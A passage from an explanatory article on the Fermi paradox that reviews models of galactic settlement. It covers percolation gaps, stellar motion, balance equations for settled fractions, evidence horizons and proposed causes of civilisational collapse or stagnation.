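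Hair and Hedman rejected Landis's explanation. In a gap of that size, the nearest settlers would be at most 15 light-years away, and Hair and Hedman thought it highly unlikely that humans could have broadcast and listened for decades without either side noticing the other. But they assume that the settlers transmit or listen, so their objection applies more to the Great Silence than to Fact A. Wiley counts 52 stars within 15 light-years of Earth, so even a gap this small would leave dozens of systems unvisited.

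*Astrobiological Complexity with Probabilistic Cellular Automata* (Vukotić and Ćirković, 2012) models life as well as settlement on a flat grid, where each cell has its own level of biological and technological development. Larger connected clusters were much rarer, and doubling the minimum size left about 30% as many. Cartin notes that most technological clusters were around 330 light-years across and few were much larger.

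### The stars around the Sun

Real stars don't form a grid, so Cartin used the catalogued positions of 5,481 star systems within 130 light-years of the Sun. The program marks systems as occupied one at a time, in random order, and links any two occupied systems within ship range of each other. In an example with the 30 nearest systems and a range of eight light-years, the first 16 occupied systems form five separate groups, and the seventeenth joins two of them, leaving four.

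Cartin ran this 1,000 times for each ship range and repeated the analysis for 2,182 bright single stars, which are Sun-like or somewhat dimmer. Here p is the probability that settlers occupy a system within their reach.

| Systems included | Ship range (light-years) | Average number of neighbours | Lowest p at which settlers reach the Sun | Systems in the Sun's group if p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
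| All | 6.5 | 1.8 | 0.39 | 91 |
| All | 9.8 | 5.8 | 0.15 | 2,111 |
| All | 13 | 13.4 | 0.09 | 5,138 |
| Bright single stars | 13 | 3.1 | 0.42 | 8 |
| Bright single stars | 16 | 5.9 | 0.25 | 1,926 |
| Bright single stars | 20 | 10.4 | 0.17 | 2,158 |

The real positions of stars produce a kind of gap that a grid cannot. If only bright stars are counted and ships have a range of 13.7 light-years, the Sun belongs to a group of eight stars, while the largest group has 922. Settlers could occupy all 922 and still be unable to reach us. Cartin suggests that we may live in a "galactic cul-de-sac", but increasing the range by about 2%, to 14.0 light-years, would join the two groups.

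Cartin also argues that the Sun could stay empty by chance at any ship range if p is as low as one third. This follows almost directly from the rules, because the program skips each system with probability 1 − p and never goes back. At long ranges, that is the main reason the Sun stays empty, since other systems hardly ever shield it.

Cartin (2015), in *Upper limits on the probability of an interstellar civilization arising*, used the same network to estimate how common spacefaring civilisations could be nearby, given that none has reached us. The limit is strictest if their ships have a range of 23 light-years and they always settle their neighbours, in which case at most one habitable planet in 585 can have produced such a civilisation. Cartin's figures imply only about 600 habitable planets within 130 light-years, so this limit is equivalent to none having arisen within that distance.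 If ships have a short range or p is low, there is no limit, because every habitable planet nearby could have produced a spacefaring civilisation without any of them reaching us.

### How dense the targets must be

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues calculated the general condition for ships to link stationary stars. They scattered up to 10,000 settleable systems at random in a box and counted how many a typical settlement could reach in any number of hops. The result depends on η, the number of settleable systems per cubed ship range, which also appears in the front-speed formula.

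At η = 0.17, the average distance to the nearest neighbour is just within range, and a settlement can typically reach only a handful of others. At η = 0.88, the average distance to the fourth-nearest neighbour is just within range, and ships can reach nearly every system in the box. Near the Sun, η = 0.88 corresponds to a range of 7.3 light-years if every system is settleable, 16 if one in ten is, and 34 if one in a hundred is.

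Cartin's results for bright stars fit this well. At the density of these stars, the condition gives a range of 15.5 light-years, and the largest connected group in Cartin's network grows from 528 stars at 13 light-years to 1,926 at 16. The network of all systems is less connected than expected, with only 39% of them in the largest group at 9.8 light-years. This is probably because surveys miss dim stars. Cartin found that the number of catalogued systems grows as distance to the power 2.13, whereas a uniform density would give a power of 3.

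The same condition can include Landis's P. If only a third of settlements expand, those that do are a third as dense, so ships need the cube root of three times the range to link them. If every system is settleable, the required range rises from 7.3 to 10.5 light-years. At that range, about one system in forty would still have no expanding settlement within reach. Percolation can therefore leave large gaps among stationary stars, but only if ship range is close to the minimum that allows expansion.

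### Persistence

In *Persistence solves Fermi Paradox but challenges SETI projects* (2001), the Brazilian physicist Osame Kinouchi proposed another reason why gaps might survive. He compared us to an Amazonian people whom outsiders have never contacted. Aircraft could have reached these people long ago, but they would be wrong to conclude from their isolation that there is no global civilisation.

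In some systems of randomly wandering particles, the share of places that none of them has visited by time t follows

U(t) = U∞ + Ct^(−θ),

where U∞ is the share that will never have a visitor, and C and θ are constants. The second term shrinks far more slowly than exponential decay. If θ is 0.5, for example, each halving takes until four times the age at which the last one was complete, so a halving at one million years is followed by others at four million and 16 million. Physicists call this persistence.

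Kinouchi adds a selection effect. Contact with a more advanced civilisation usually destroys the less advanced one's independence, so a civilisation that is still independent should expect to find itself in an unvisited place, however rare such places are. Unvisited places also tend to lie close together, so Kinouchi thinks searches of nearby stars are misdirected.

The selection effect explains why we would be in a gap if gaps exist, but it isn't evidence that they do. Kinouchi relies on persistence to argue that they exist, but gives no value of θ for a galaxy. The formula also describes particles that move at random, whereas settlers who look for empty systems would find them sooner.

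*Invasion percolation solves Fermi Paradox but challenges SETI projects* (Galera, Galanti and Kinouchi, 2018) replaces the wandering particles with a generalised form of invasion percolation. In the standard form, each site has a random difficulty, and the settled cluster always grows into the easiest site on its boundary. If the numbers in the grid above are difficulties, settlers from C3 take C4 first, then perhaps D3, then E3 and E4, leaving the harder systems next to home for later. The cluster grows slowly, with branches and large voids.

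Invasion percolation has the advantage over Landis's model of producing voids of many sizes without a finely chosen value of P. But in its standard form, settlers eventually take the difficult sites too, once nothing easier remains. The voids are therefore temporary, and whether they could last for billions of years depends on how long each step takes.

### How gaps close

Wiley's main criticism of Landis is that settlements wouldn't keep the same attitude to expansion for ever. Landis accepted that the model was very simple, but thought extended versions would still leave some regions unvisited. Wiley tested two extensions on a cubic grid with P at one third. Without them, the expansion stopped because all the expanding settlements were trapped, which can happen by chance even when P is slightly above the threshold.

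In one version, each settlement had a 1% chance per time step of switching between expanding and stopping. Settlers then broke out and kept spreading. Wiley argues that any rate of switching above zero lets them reach every system, given enough time. A gap is walled off by many settlements that have stopped expanding, and a single switch is enough to open it. If 50 settlements surround a gap, the chance that at least one switches in a given step is about 40%. For such a wall to last a billion years on average, each settlement would have to keep the same policy for an average of about 50 billion years, several times the age of the Galaxy.

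In the other version, settlements died after 20 time steps. When a settlement in the wall died, its trapped neighbours could settle the empty system and pass through it. If settlements die too quickly, the whole civilisation dies out before reaching every system. Otherwise, settlers eventually reach every system, but not all systems stay occupied, because settlements die.

The motion of the stars restarts stalled fronts and also opens these walls, even if no settlement dies or changes its policy. A settled star moving at 30 kilometres per second crosses a gap of 30 light-years in 300,000 years and one of 1,000 light-years in ten million. Cartin (2015) concedes that the Sun's neighbours change position within 1,000 to 10,000 years, perhaps about as long as a new settlement needs to send a ship to another star.

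With Landis's figure of five suitable stars within 30 light-years, the movement of the stars would bring a new one within range of a trapped settlement about every 80,000 years. The walls hold only if expanding settlements usually die, or stop expanding for good, before that happens.

### Waiting for the right star

The motion of stars doesn't fill gaps that settlers leave on purpose. Jacob Haqq-Misra and Thomas Fauchez suggest in *Galactic settlement of low-mass stars as a resolution to the Fermi paradox* that settlers avoid stars like the Sun and choose smaller ones, which last longer. The Sun's lifetime is about ten billion years. Orange stars called K dwarfs last 17 to 70 billion years, and the even smaller red stars called M dwarfs can last more than 100 billion.

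The idea builds on a 2021 proposal by Hansen and Zuckerman. A civilisation whose star is ageing could wait until a smaller star passes close by, and move there before its own planet becomes uninhabitable. The average wait is inversely proportional to the square of its ships' range, so a civilisation that can wait four times as long needs only half the range.

Haqq-Misra and Fauchez calculated how far settlers would need to be able to travel to occupy every star of one type. The expansion keeps growing only if each settlement can reach, on average, more than one suitable star. K dwarfs make up 13% of stars, so if only they are suitable, each settlement has to wait for eight stars to pass within range (8 × 0.13 = 1.04). The number of settlements then grows by only about 4% in each wave, and settling all the K dwarfs takes 508 waves.

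| Stars settled | Share of all stars | Waves of settlement | Range needed to finish in 2 billion years | Range needed to finish in 2 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M dwarfs | 73% | 62 | 0.3 light-years | 9 light-years |
| K dwarfs | 13% | 508 | 1.7 light-years | 53 light-years |
| Sun-like stars | 6% | 936 | 3.3 light-years | 100 light-years |

If the stars stood still, settlers would need a range of about 14 light-years to link nearly all the K dwarfs. Waiting for stars to pass close by reduces this to 1.7 light-years, less than half the distance to the nearest star today. The ship would still have to match speeds with a star passing at about 48 kilometres per second. The calculation also assumes that every passing star is unsettled, which becomes less true as the Galaxy fills.

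In this scenario, Sun-like stars would stay empty only if settlers everywhere kept the same preference for up to two billion years. Hart thought sociology could not explain that kind of uniform choice. Haqq-Misra and Fauchez acknowledge that travellers might come for other reasons, such as an interest in planets that already have life.

The proposal is at least testable, because settlers who occupied every M dwarf would have a settlement at Proxima Centauri, the star nearest to the Sun.

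## How a settled galaxy can keep empty systems

The motion of the stars eventually brings the gaps that percolation leaves within reach of settlers, but a settled system doesn't necessarily stay settled. Polynesians lived on Pitcairn Island in the South Pacific until about the 1400s, and then perhaps nobody did until mutineers from HMS *Bounty* landed in 1790. Scientific American's *Alone in a Crowded Milky Way* suggests that Earth may likewise be between periods of settlement. Caleb Scharf, who wrote the article, also worked on the 2019 model of Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues. That model also covers the region behind the settlement front, where old settlements die and ships from other systems bring new settlers.

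### The balance equation

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues follow the settled fraction X, the share of settleable systems that have a settlement at a given time. It changes at the rate

dX/dt = X(1 − X)/T_l − X/T_s

The first term is the rate of new settlements. Each settlement can send a ship to another settleable system, on average, once per launch time T_l, but only a fraction 1 − X of those systems are empty. The second term is the rate at which settlements die. If settlements last T_s years on average, a fraction 1/T_s of them die each year.

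Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 settleable systems have settlements, the launch time is 1 million years and the settlement lifetime is 1.25 million years. In a million years, each settlement has one chance to launch. Since 80% of the possible destinations are empty, the 200 settlements start 160 new ones. Over the same period 160 settlements die (200/1.25), so the total stays at 200, although which systems are settled changes.

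To find this plateau for any pair of times, set dX/dt to zero and divide by X:

(1 − X)/T_l = 1/T_s, and so X = 1 − T_l/T_s.

A settlement has T_s/T_l chances to launch during its lifetime. At the plateau, an average of one of these chances results in a new settlement in an empty system, which is just enough to replace the original settlement when it dies.

| Settlement lifetime divided by launch time | Settled fraction at the plateau |
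|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0 |
| 1.01 | 1% |
| 1.25 | 20% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 99% |

If settlements don't last as long as the launch time, the expansion dies out, because each settlement founds fewer than one successor on average, even when every other system is empty.

Ecologists use the same equation for species that live in scattered patches of habitat, where local populations die out and migrants from other patches replace them. Grilli, Barabás and Allesina point out in *Metapopulation Persistence in Random Fragmented Landscapes* (2015) that models of infectious disease also have this form. Settling a system corresponds to infecting a person, and the death of a settlement corresponds to recovery. A disease disappears if each patient infects, on average, fewer than one other person before recovering.

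The equation describes averages and leaves out chance. If launches and deaths happen at random, an expansion that starts from one settlement has a probability of T_l/T_s of dying out early. In the example that is 80%, so most civilisations that tried to settle the Galaxy would fail, but one success would be enough to settle it. A successful expansion would approach the plateau in about 100 million years according to the equation, or somewhat longer if the motion of the stars limits how fast it spreads.

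A launch time of a million years is plausible if few systems are settleable. With a ship range of ten light-years, the average launch time is about 53,000 years if one system in ten is settleable, and a million years if one in 80 is. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues call this scarcity the Aurora effect, after a Kim Stanley Robinson novel in which a world turns out to be habitable but not settleable. Failed expeditions also lengthen the launch time, because only ships that establish a settlement count towards T_l.

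### Clusters that outlive the average

To test the equation, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues ran 117 simulations with different settleable fractions and settlement lifetimes. Each simulation had 10,000 settleable systems moving at random in a box, with the stellar densities and speeds found near the Sun. Ships had a range of ten light-years and travelled at 0.01c. At least 1% of the systems had settlements at the start. Each run lasted 20 times T_c, the average time before stellar motion brings another settleable system within range.

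The results agreed with the equation over most of the range. Where settleable systems were plentiful, however, the settled fraction was lower than the equation predicts, because settlers send a ship only after a settlement has died, and the system then stays empty during the voyage. If t_p is the time a ship takes to cover its full range, the corrected plateau is

X = (T_s − T_l)/(T_s + t_p).

For these ships, t_p is 1,000 years. If settlements also last 1,000 years and the launch time is ten years, X falls from 99% to about 50%. If settlements last a million years, the correction is negligible.

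Where settleable systems were scarcer, some populations that should have died out survived. In one run, settlements lasted 125,000 years and the average launch time was 210,000 years, so each settlement should have founded about 0.6 successors, and the plateau should have been zero. But a significant number survived in local clusters.

The average launch time is misleading here because it combines two very different situations. About 34% of the systems in this run had a settleable neighbour within range at any moment, and a settlement there could launch after 1,250 years. The other 66% had to wait 318,000 years on average for a neighbour to come into range. A new settlement is more likely than a random system to have a neighbour within range, because its founders have just come from one, which it can resettle later.

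Some systems also have many neighbours by chance. At the density in this run, the average system has 0.42 neighbours, but about 90 of the 10,000 would have three or more. In such a group, a new ship can resettle a system within about 2,000 years of its settlement dying, so the group dies out only if all its settlements die at nearly the same time. Its members also settle other systems that drift past, and these can start new clusters elsewhere.

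Grilli and colleagues found a similar effect in their model of habitats. A species survives more easily in randomly scattered patches than in a regular grid with the same average connectivity, because a few well-connected patches can keep supplying colonists to the rest. Unlike habitat patches, however, stars move. Two stars that pass at 30 kilometres per second stay within ten light-years of each other for at most about 200,000 years, so a cluster of settlements must keep gaining new members to last, unless its stars move together.

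Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues treated a run as empty if settlers survived only by repeatedly resettling a handful of systems from one another, like the isolated pairs described earlier. These runs used about six systems at most, far fewer than the other surviving runs, in which settlers had occupied about half or more of the 10,000 systems at some point during the second half of the run. The empty regions around clusters are therefore not permanently empty.

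In one run with a few clusters of tens of systems each, the chance that a system would go a million years without a settlement was about 89%. If the risk were the same in every million years, the chance would fall to 31% over ten million years and to about one in 100,000 over 100 million. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues expect clustering to slow this decline, but their simulations were too short to show it, as the run with 125,000-year settlements covered only about six million years.

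### The evidence horizon

Fact A is consistent with a settlement that died out long ago. Jason Wright, who also worked on the 2019 model, argues in Nautilus' *Galactic Settlement and the Fermi Paradox* (2020) that the useful question is whether anyone has settled the Solar System recently, because time eventually buries or destroys any technology that nobody maintains. "Recently" here means within the evidence horizon, the furthest back that we could still recognise the traces.

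Schmidt and Frank (2018), in *The Silurian Hypothesis*, asked whether we could tell if an industrial civilisation had existed on Earth millions of years before ours. They concluded that we would be unlikely to find objects or fossils from one that existed more than about 4 million years ago. Cities cover less than 1% of the Earth's surface today, and the oldest large area of ancient ground still exposed, in the Negev Desert, is about 1.8 million years old. Fossils are so rare that we have only a handful of nearly complete dinosaurs for every 100,000 years in which dinosaurs lived.

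Chemical traces can last much longer. Burning fossil fuels has changed the proportions of carbon isotopes in the oceans, fertilisers have done the same for nitrogen, and industry has released unusual amounts of metals. Deep-sea sediment builds up by at most a few centimetres per thousand years, so the industrial era so far will leave a layer no more than a few centimetres thick. But natural events leave similar layers. About 56 million years ago, a rapid release of carbon warmed the Earth by 5–7°C, and most of the chemical changes in rocks of that age are in the same direction as today's and similar in size.

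Plastics, synthetic chemicals or plutonium-244 (half-life about 81 million years) would be more distinctive, but nobody knows how long plastics remain detectable in sediment, and another civilisation might never have made them. Schmidt and Frank strongly doubt that an earlier industrial civilisation existed, but they think researchers should look for such traces in ancient sediments. *The Search for Technosignatures* suggests focusing on periods when other stars passed close to the Sun. This fits the settlement model, in which settlers often wait for a close approach.

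Wright (2017), in *Prior Indigenous Technological Species*, argues that if a civilisation had affected the whole planet as much as ours has at any time in the past few hundred million years, it would probably have left a noticeable layer in the geological record. Over billions of years, plate tectonics would destroy nearly all the evidence on Earth, but structures buried on the Moon or Mars might survive.

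A small probe would be much harder to notice. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011), in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, argue that our searches have been so limited that an uncrewed probe could be in the Solar System now without our knowing. The evidence horizon therefore depends on what the visitors did and where, and could range from zero for a small probe to hundreds of millions of years for heavy industry on Earth.

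Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues used a horizon of one million years. They chose it because of the length of their simulations, and describe it as a lower limit.

### How long Earth could have stayed empty

If settlers arrive independently of one another, an empty settleable system receives them at an average rate of X/T_l. The chance that it has had no settlement for at least t years is then

P = e^(−Xt/T_l).

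With a launch time of 1 million years and a settlement lifetime of 1.25 million, one settleable system in five is occupied at any time (X = 0.2), and an empty system waits an average of five million years for settlers. A system that is empty now, as ours is, has an 82% chance of having had no settlement in the past million years, but only a 14% chance of having had none in the past ten million. For a system chosen at random, the 82% falls to 65%, because there is a one-in-five chance that it is occupied now.

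Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues give the example of a galaxy where 3% of systems are settleable and settlements last a million years. They put the chance that Earth has gone unvisited for a million years at about 10%. Their formulas give a launch time of about 350,000 years, a settled fraction of 65% and a chance of 15%, which is close enough. But a longer horizon makes a very large difference:

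| Time without a settlement | 20% settled, launch time 1 million years | 65% settled, launch time 350,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 82% | 15% |
| 4 million years | 45% | 0.05% |
| 10 million years | 14% | 1 in 150 million |
| 100 million years | 1 in 500 million | effectively zero |

A horizon of one million years seems too short for both galaxies. Schmidt and Frank were considering a civilisation like ours, which has been industrial for about 300 years. If sediment builds up by two centimetres per thousand years, a settlement that lasted 1.25 million years would span 25 metres of sediment. But Schmidt and Frank point out that a civilisation has to become more sustainable to last, so its traces might become fainter. We could perhaps have missed a million-year settlement if it had little effect on the planet or stayed off Earth. If it had heavy industry on Earth, the right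 horizon is probably closer to Wright's few hundred million years, and neither galaxy would then explain why we have found nothing.

### How closely the two times must match

For a galaxy to stay partly settled, its settlements must last longer than the launch time. Often they can't last much longer, or settlers would have reached Earth too recently. The table shows which settlement lifetimes allow both a lasting population in the Galaxy and at least a 10% chance that Earth stayed empty up to the horizon.

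| Launch time | Horizon of 1 million years | Horizon of 10 million years | Horizon of 100 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 years | 100,000–130,000 years | 100,000–102,400 years | 100,000–100,230 years |
| 1 million years | Anything over 1 million | 1–1.3 million years | 1–1.02 million years |
| 10 million years | Anything over 10 million | Anything over 10 million | 10–13 million years |

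The match has to be very close if the launch time is much shorter than the horizon. It doesn't matter if the launch time is more than about half the horizon, because settlers then arrive so rarely that an empty system could have gone unvisited for the whole horizon even in a nearly full galaxy. However, our system would have to be one of the few empty ones, and the galaxy's settlements would have to last for millions of years.

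Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, make a general argument against partly occupied galaxies. In their model, civilisations appear at each empty site at a rate λ_B and disappear from occupied ones at a rate λ_D. Births and deaths balance when (1 − F)λ_B = Fλ_D, where F is the occupied fraction. If r is the birth rate divided by the death rate, then

F = r/(1 + r).

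F is close to zero for small r and close to one for large r, with a short transition in between. Kipping and Lewis argue that we have no idea of the scale of r, so every power of ten should count as equally likely. If r could be anything from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, F has less than a 10% chance of lying between 0.1 and 0.9.

The settlement equation has an even narrower transition. For X to be between 10% and 90%, the settlement lifetime must be between 1.11 and 10 times the launch time. On the same assumption, the chance of this is less than 5%. The lifetimes that lead to an empty galaxy, those shorter than the launch time, span ten powers of ten, while those that leave it up to 90% settled span only one. If we rule out a galaxy more than 90% settled because no other civilisation has settled Earth, an empty galaxy is ten times as likely as a partly settled one.

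These odds depend on the range we allow for the ratio. We have no evidence that it could be as low as 10⁻¹⁰ or as high as 10¹⁰, and a narrower range would make a partly settled galaxy more likely. The argument is a reason not to expect a close match, but it doesn't rule one out.

Kipping and Lewis also consider whether the Galaxy might be partly settled because an expansion is still under way. They argue that this would require another coincidence, since the Galaxy would fill in less than about a billion years and we would have to be living during that period.

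New civilisations could keep a small part of the Galaxy occupied even if settlement and death rates do not closely match. Schleicher and Bovino model this in *The Fermi paradox: Impact of astrophysical processes and dynamical evolution* (2022). Their equations have similar terms for settlement and death, but also let civilisations evolve on planets with animal life and do not assume that the Galaxy has reached a balance. In some cases, civilisations occupied between one in ten million and one in a hundred habitable systems. The results depended mainly on how long civilisations last and how quickly they settle other systems. Supernovae and other astrophysical disasters changed the number by only about a factor of two.

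If settlements last 500,000 years and the launch time is a million years, every expansion eventually dies out. But if a new civilisation arises in each empty system once every ten billion years on average, about one system in 10,000 is occupied at any time. This requires no fine balance, but it leaves the Galaxy almost empty.

### Can one average lifetime stand for all settlements?

Settlements would presumably differ in how long they last. If each new settlement's lifetime is random, the plateau depends only on the average lifetime, but a few long-lived settlements can account for most of that average. Suppose that 99% last 100,000 years and 1% last 100 million, with a launch time of a million years. A typical settlement ends long before it can launch, but the average lifetime is 1.1 million years and the plateau is 9%. At any moment, about nine in ten existing settlements belong to the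 long-lived 1%. If the long-lived settlements lasted a billion years instead, the plateau would be 90%.

The effect is stronger if settlements inherit their lifetimes from the settlements that founded them, perhaps because they share institutions or technology. Suppose the launch time is a million years, and one lineage, whose settlements last 1.25 million years, has settled 20% of systems. A second lineage then arrives whose settlements last 2.5 million years. With 80% of systems still empty, each of its settlements founds two others on average, so it spreads until only 40% are empty. At that point, each settlement of the first lineage founds only half a new settlement on average, and the lineage dies out. The settled fraction has risen from 20% to 60%, and the chance that Earth stayed empty for ten million years has fallen from 14% to 0.25%.

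Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues acknowledge that their model includes no variation or improvement over time, and expect the fastest-expanding settlements to dominate a real expansion. They make this point about the speed of settlement, but it also makes a stable plateau at 20% less likely. Successful lineages would tend to fill the Galaxy unless something limited the lifetimes of all settlements or kept launch times long. A shortage of settleable systems would affect every lineage, but settlers could partly overcome it by building longer-range ships.

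### Settled neighbours and missing signals

Even if the two times match, the model explains only Fact A. In the galaxy with a 20% plateau, one system in 80 is settleable and one in five of those is settled, so one star in 400 has a settlement. The whole Galaxy would have roughly 250 million settlements, with about 24 within 100 light-years of Earth and the nearest typically about 31 light-years away. Kipping and Lewis note that modern searches cover between 1,000 and 10,000 targets. A search of 10,000 stars would include about 25 with settlements.

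To also explain why we have detected no signals, we would have to assume that settlements rarely transmit, or that their signals are too weak or of the wrong kind for us to detect. A settlement that counts as dead because it has stopped launching ships could still be transmitting, so there may be more possible sources than the settled fraction suggests.

Clusters help only a little. If Earth is in an empty region between clusters, its nearest settled neighbours could be farther away than in an evenly settled galaxy. But the run with 125,000-year settlements simulated a box only about 460 light-years across, and it contained clusters throughout. If Earth were in a region like that, there would still be settlements within a few hundred light-years of us.

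Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues point out that the Solar System might not be settleable, or that settlers might leave it alone because it has life. Earth could then stay unsettled for billions of years, even if civilisations' lifetimes and launch times didn't match, while nearly every settleable system around us was occupied. They argue that the Milky Way should then be full of stars with potentially detectable technology, which would make the silence harder to explain.

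Scharf suggests using the European Space Agency's Gaia map of a billion objects to find and search regions where the arrangement of stars would favour clusters of settlements. In the simulations, clusters formed where settleable systems happened to be close together. Gaia can show where stars are close together or moving together, but not which are settleable.

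## Why expansion might stop or reverse

In the balance equation, settlements die out at a fixed average rate, whatever the cause. Researchers have proposed causes ranging from exhausted resources to a loss of interest in expanding. A civilisation could collapse or lose interest before it launches its first ship. An expansion already under way could reverse if settlements die out in less than the launch time, so that their number falls.

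### Growth that runs out of resources

Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, argue from resource use on Earth that a population whose consumption grows exponentially eventually needs more than its surroundings can supply, and then either slows its growth or collapses. They cite Easter Island, where they think depleted resources contributed to a large fall in population, and contrast it with the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert, whose numbers grew slowly. If other civilisations face the same limits, the fast-growing ones collapse, perhaps on their home planet or only after settling the Galaxy, while the slow-growing ones last but have not reached us yet. We can then conclude from the absence of visitors only that no civilisation has kept up exponential growth across the Galaxy.

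The argument that limits to growth would stop expansion assumes that exponential growth can't last and that settling the Galaxy requires it. The first assumption is hard to deny for physical resources, although *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* describes an unresolved debate over whether such limits constrain economies.

The second premise looks wrong. Haqq-Misra and Baum treat Hart's frontier, which moves outward at a tenth of the speed of light, as a case of exponential growth. But the volume inside it grows only as the cube of time, so its yearly growth rate is 3 divided by the number of years since expansion began. Even if the frontier never slows, that rate falls a thousandfold, from 0.3% after 1,000 years to 0.0003% after a million.

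A civilisation that didn't slow down would run into the overcrowding limit that von Hoerner described. Wiley recounts a similar calculation from 2002 by Colin McInnes, in which a civilisation starts on one planet and grows by 1% a year. It reaches the limit after about 8,000 years, at a radius of 300 light-years, and then collapses. With a more realistic front speed of 0.05c, Wiley puts the limit at 15 light-years and 7,000 years. But McInnes also considered a civilisation that grows exponentially only at its frontier and restrains itself wherever resources run short. That civilisation would fill the Galaxy in a few million years. Restraint on full worlds therefore wouldn't prevent expansion unless it extended to the frontier too, as in Newman and Sagan's zero-growth case.

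Wiley also draws the opposite conclusion from the human examples. It was rapidly expanding societies, not the !Kung San, that settled much of the Earth, and they did so without collapsing first. World population may level off this century, long before anyone reaches another star, so a civilisation could get through the dangerous stage and expand afterwards. Haqq-Misra and Baum accept that a slower-growing humanity could still settle other stars, and that the limit to exponential growth might lie beyond a single planet.

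### Burnout or a turn to stability

A civilisation might also fail to slow down in time. Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, base this idea on a 2007 study of cities by Bettencourt and colleagues, who found that wealth, patents, crime and other products of social contact grow faster than population. They scale as N^β, where N is the population and β is often about 1.2, so a city with twice as many people produces 2.3 times as much. With the constants simplified, the growth equation is

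dN/dt = aN^β − bN.

The first term is the growth that the city's resources allow, and the second subtracts what is needed to maintain the people already there. If β is 1, growth is exponential. If β is greater than 1, the growth rate keeps rising, and the population in the equation becomes infinite in a finite time. Without the maintenance term, this takes 1/((β − 1)r) years, where r is the initial growth rate, or 500 years for β = 1.2 and initial growth of 1% a year.

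Real cities run short of something they need before their growth becomes infinite, unless an innovation changes how they work and starts a new cycle of growth. Each new cycle begins with more people, so it leaves less time for the next innovation. With β = 1.2, a population 32 times larger has half as long. Eventually the civilisation cannot innovate in time, or a war or natural disaster delays the innovation, and the civilisation collapses. Wong and Bartlett call this asymptotic burnout. They suggest that the internet could make a whole planet behave like a single city.

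In their calculation, a civilisation with β below 2 could in principle survive for ever by meeting every deadline. This holds if the starting population rises by the same number of people each cycle. If it doubles each cycle, however, the intervals between deadlines add up to a finite time for any β above 1. With β = 1.2 and a first interval of 500 years, every deadline falls within about 3,900 years.

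The alternative to burnout is a "homeostatic awakening", in which a civilisation recognises where it is heading and puts stability ahead of growth. Either outcome ends its expansion. The civilisation has to complete the change before it burns out, and some might not notice the danger in time. Wong and Bartlett give small-scale precedents, including the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals, the whaling moratorium and the fall in nuclear warheads from over 70,000 to under 14,000.

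Wong and Bartlett acknowledge that there is no evidence for the hypothesis yet. Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, object that what is true of cities need not be true of civilisations. The scaling varies even among cities, and for crime in India β averages 0.87. Angkor and Babylon, two of Wong and Bartlett's examples of collapse, were local failures whose knowledge and resources passed to successor states. Societies at an earlier stage can also learn from those ahead of them. Jackson and Criado-Perez claim only that some civilisations might escape burnout, not that most would, but some would be enough for an expansion.

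Burnout also poorly explains why an expansion already under way would end. The scaling comes from frequent contact between people, and settlers at different stars would wait years for a reply, so they could hardly form one city. Each settlement would have to burn out separately. Choosing stability would not rule out all settlement either, since a society of constant size could still send out a ship every hundred thousand years.

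### Population and climate

A civilisation might collapse because of the changes it makes to its own planet. *How do we know there is such a thing* explains that some impact is unavoidable, because even wind power takes up space and materials. *The Anthropocene Generalized* (Frank, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2018) models a population that changes its planet by consuming resources. Some of the simulated populations settled at a steady level, some grew too large and partly died off, and some collapsed almost to nothing.

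Savitch, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Triggering A Climate Change Dominated "Anthropocene"*, replaced the general resource with fuel that emits carbon dioxide and added a climate model. A small population N grows at the rate

R₀N(1 + (P − P₀)/ΔP),

where R₀ is its natural growth rate, P is the concentration of carbon dioxide and P₀ is the starting value. Carbon dioxide stands in for technology here, so births increase as the civilisation burns more fuel. Growth also can't exceed R₀(N_max − N), where N_max is the largest population that the planet can support. Warming causes deaths at the rate

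R₀N((T − T₀)/ΔT)²,

where T is the temperature and T₀ its starting value. The concentration of carbon dioxide rises in proportion to the population. With ΔP at 30 parts per million and ΔT at 5°C, Savitch and colleagues tuned the other values until the model matched Earth's population and temperature since 1820.

The outcome depends on how three times compare. The growth time t_G is 1/R₀. The climate time t_C is how long a full population would take to warm the planet by ΔT, and the technology time t_T is how long it would take to add ΔP of carbon dioxide. The population then declines from its peak over a time of roughly

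t_coll = max[t_C, t_G / max(√2, t_C/t_T)].

For Earth, the collapse time t_C is about half the growth time t_G and 14 times t_T. If natural growth is 0.5% a year, t_G is 200 years and t_C is about 100 years.

Four runs show how much the planet's original atmosphere matters:

| Distance from the star (Earth = 1) | Initial carbon dioxide (parts per million) | t_G/t_C | Peak population as a share of the planet's limit |
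|---|---|---|---|
| 0.974 | 9 | 181 | 0.1% |
| 1.021 | 284 | 2.7 | 53% |
| 1.029 | 5,500 | 0.25 | 89% |
| 1.06 | 24,000 | 0.09 | Over 98% |

Adding a little carbon dioxide warms a planet a lot if it has little to begin with. In the second run, the population peaks at 10.5 billion and halves over the next two centuries. The last two civilisations nearly fill their planets before the changing climate harms them, but Savitch and colleagues take about 5,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide as the limit for animal life. They conclude that most planets where a civilisation could arise are prone to a climate crisis. In most runs, the population falls by a fifth within a few centuries, and on some hot planets within decades. Even when civilisations can tolerate 10°C of warming, this takes only 384 years on average.

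But the decline follows from the model's assumptions. Nothing removes carbon dioxide and nobody changes fuel, so the planet keeps warming for as long as anyone is alive. Savitch and colleagues left the civilisation's response for later work, so their results show how quickly warming would harm a civilisation that didn't respond, but not how many civilisations would fail to respond. A civilisation that lost a fifth of its population could also recover and build starships later.

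### Losing interest

Expansion could end without any disaster. Gros, in *Expanding Advanced Civilizations in the Universe*, questions the assumption that a civilisation which once wants to expand will always want to, since human societies have changed their character within a few thousand years. Gros counts every settlement as a separate civilisation and divides them into expanding ones, E, and stagnant ones, S:

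dE/dt = (g − e_E − c_E)E + c_S S + b_E

dS/dt = c_E E − (e_S + c_S)S + b_S

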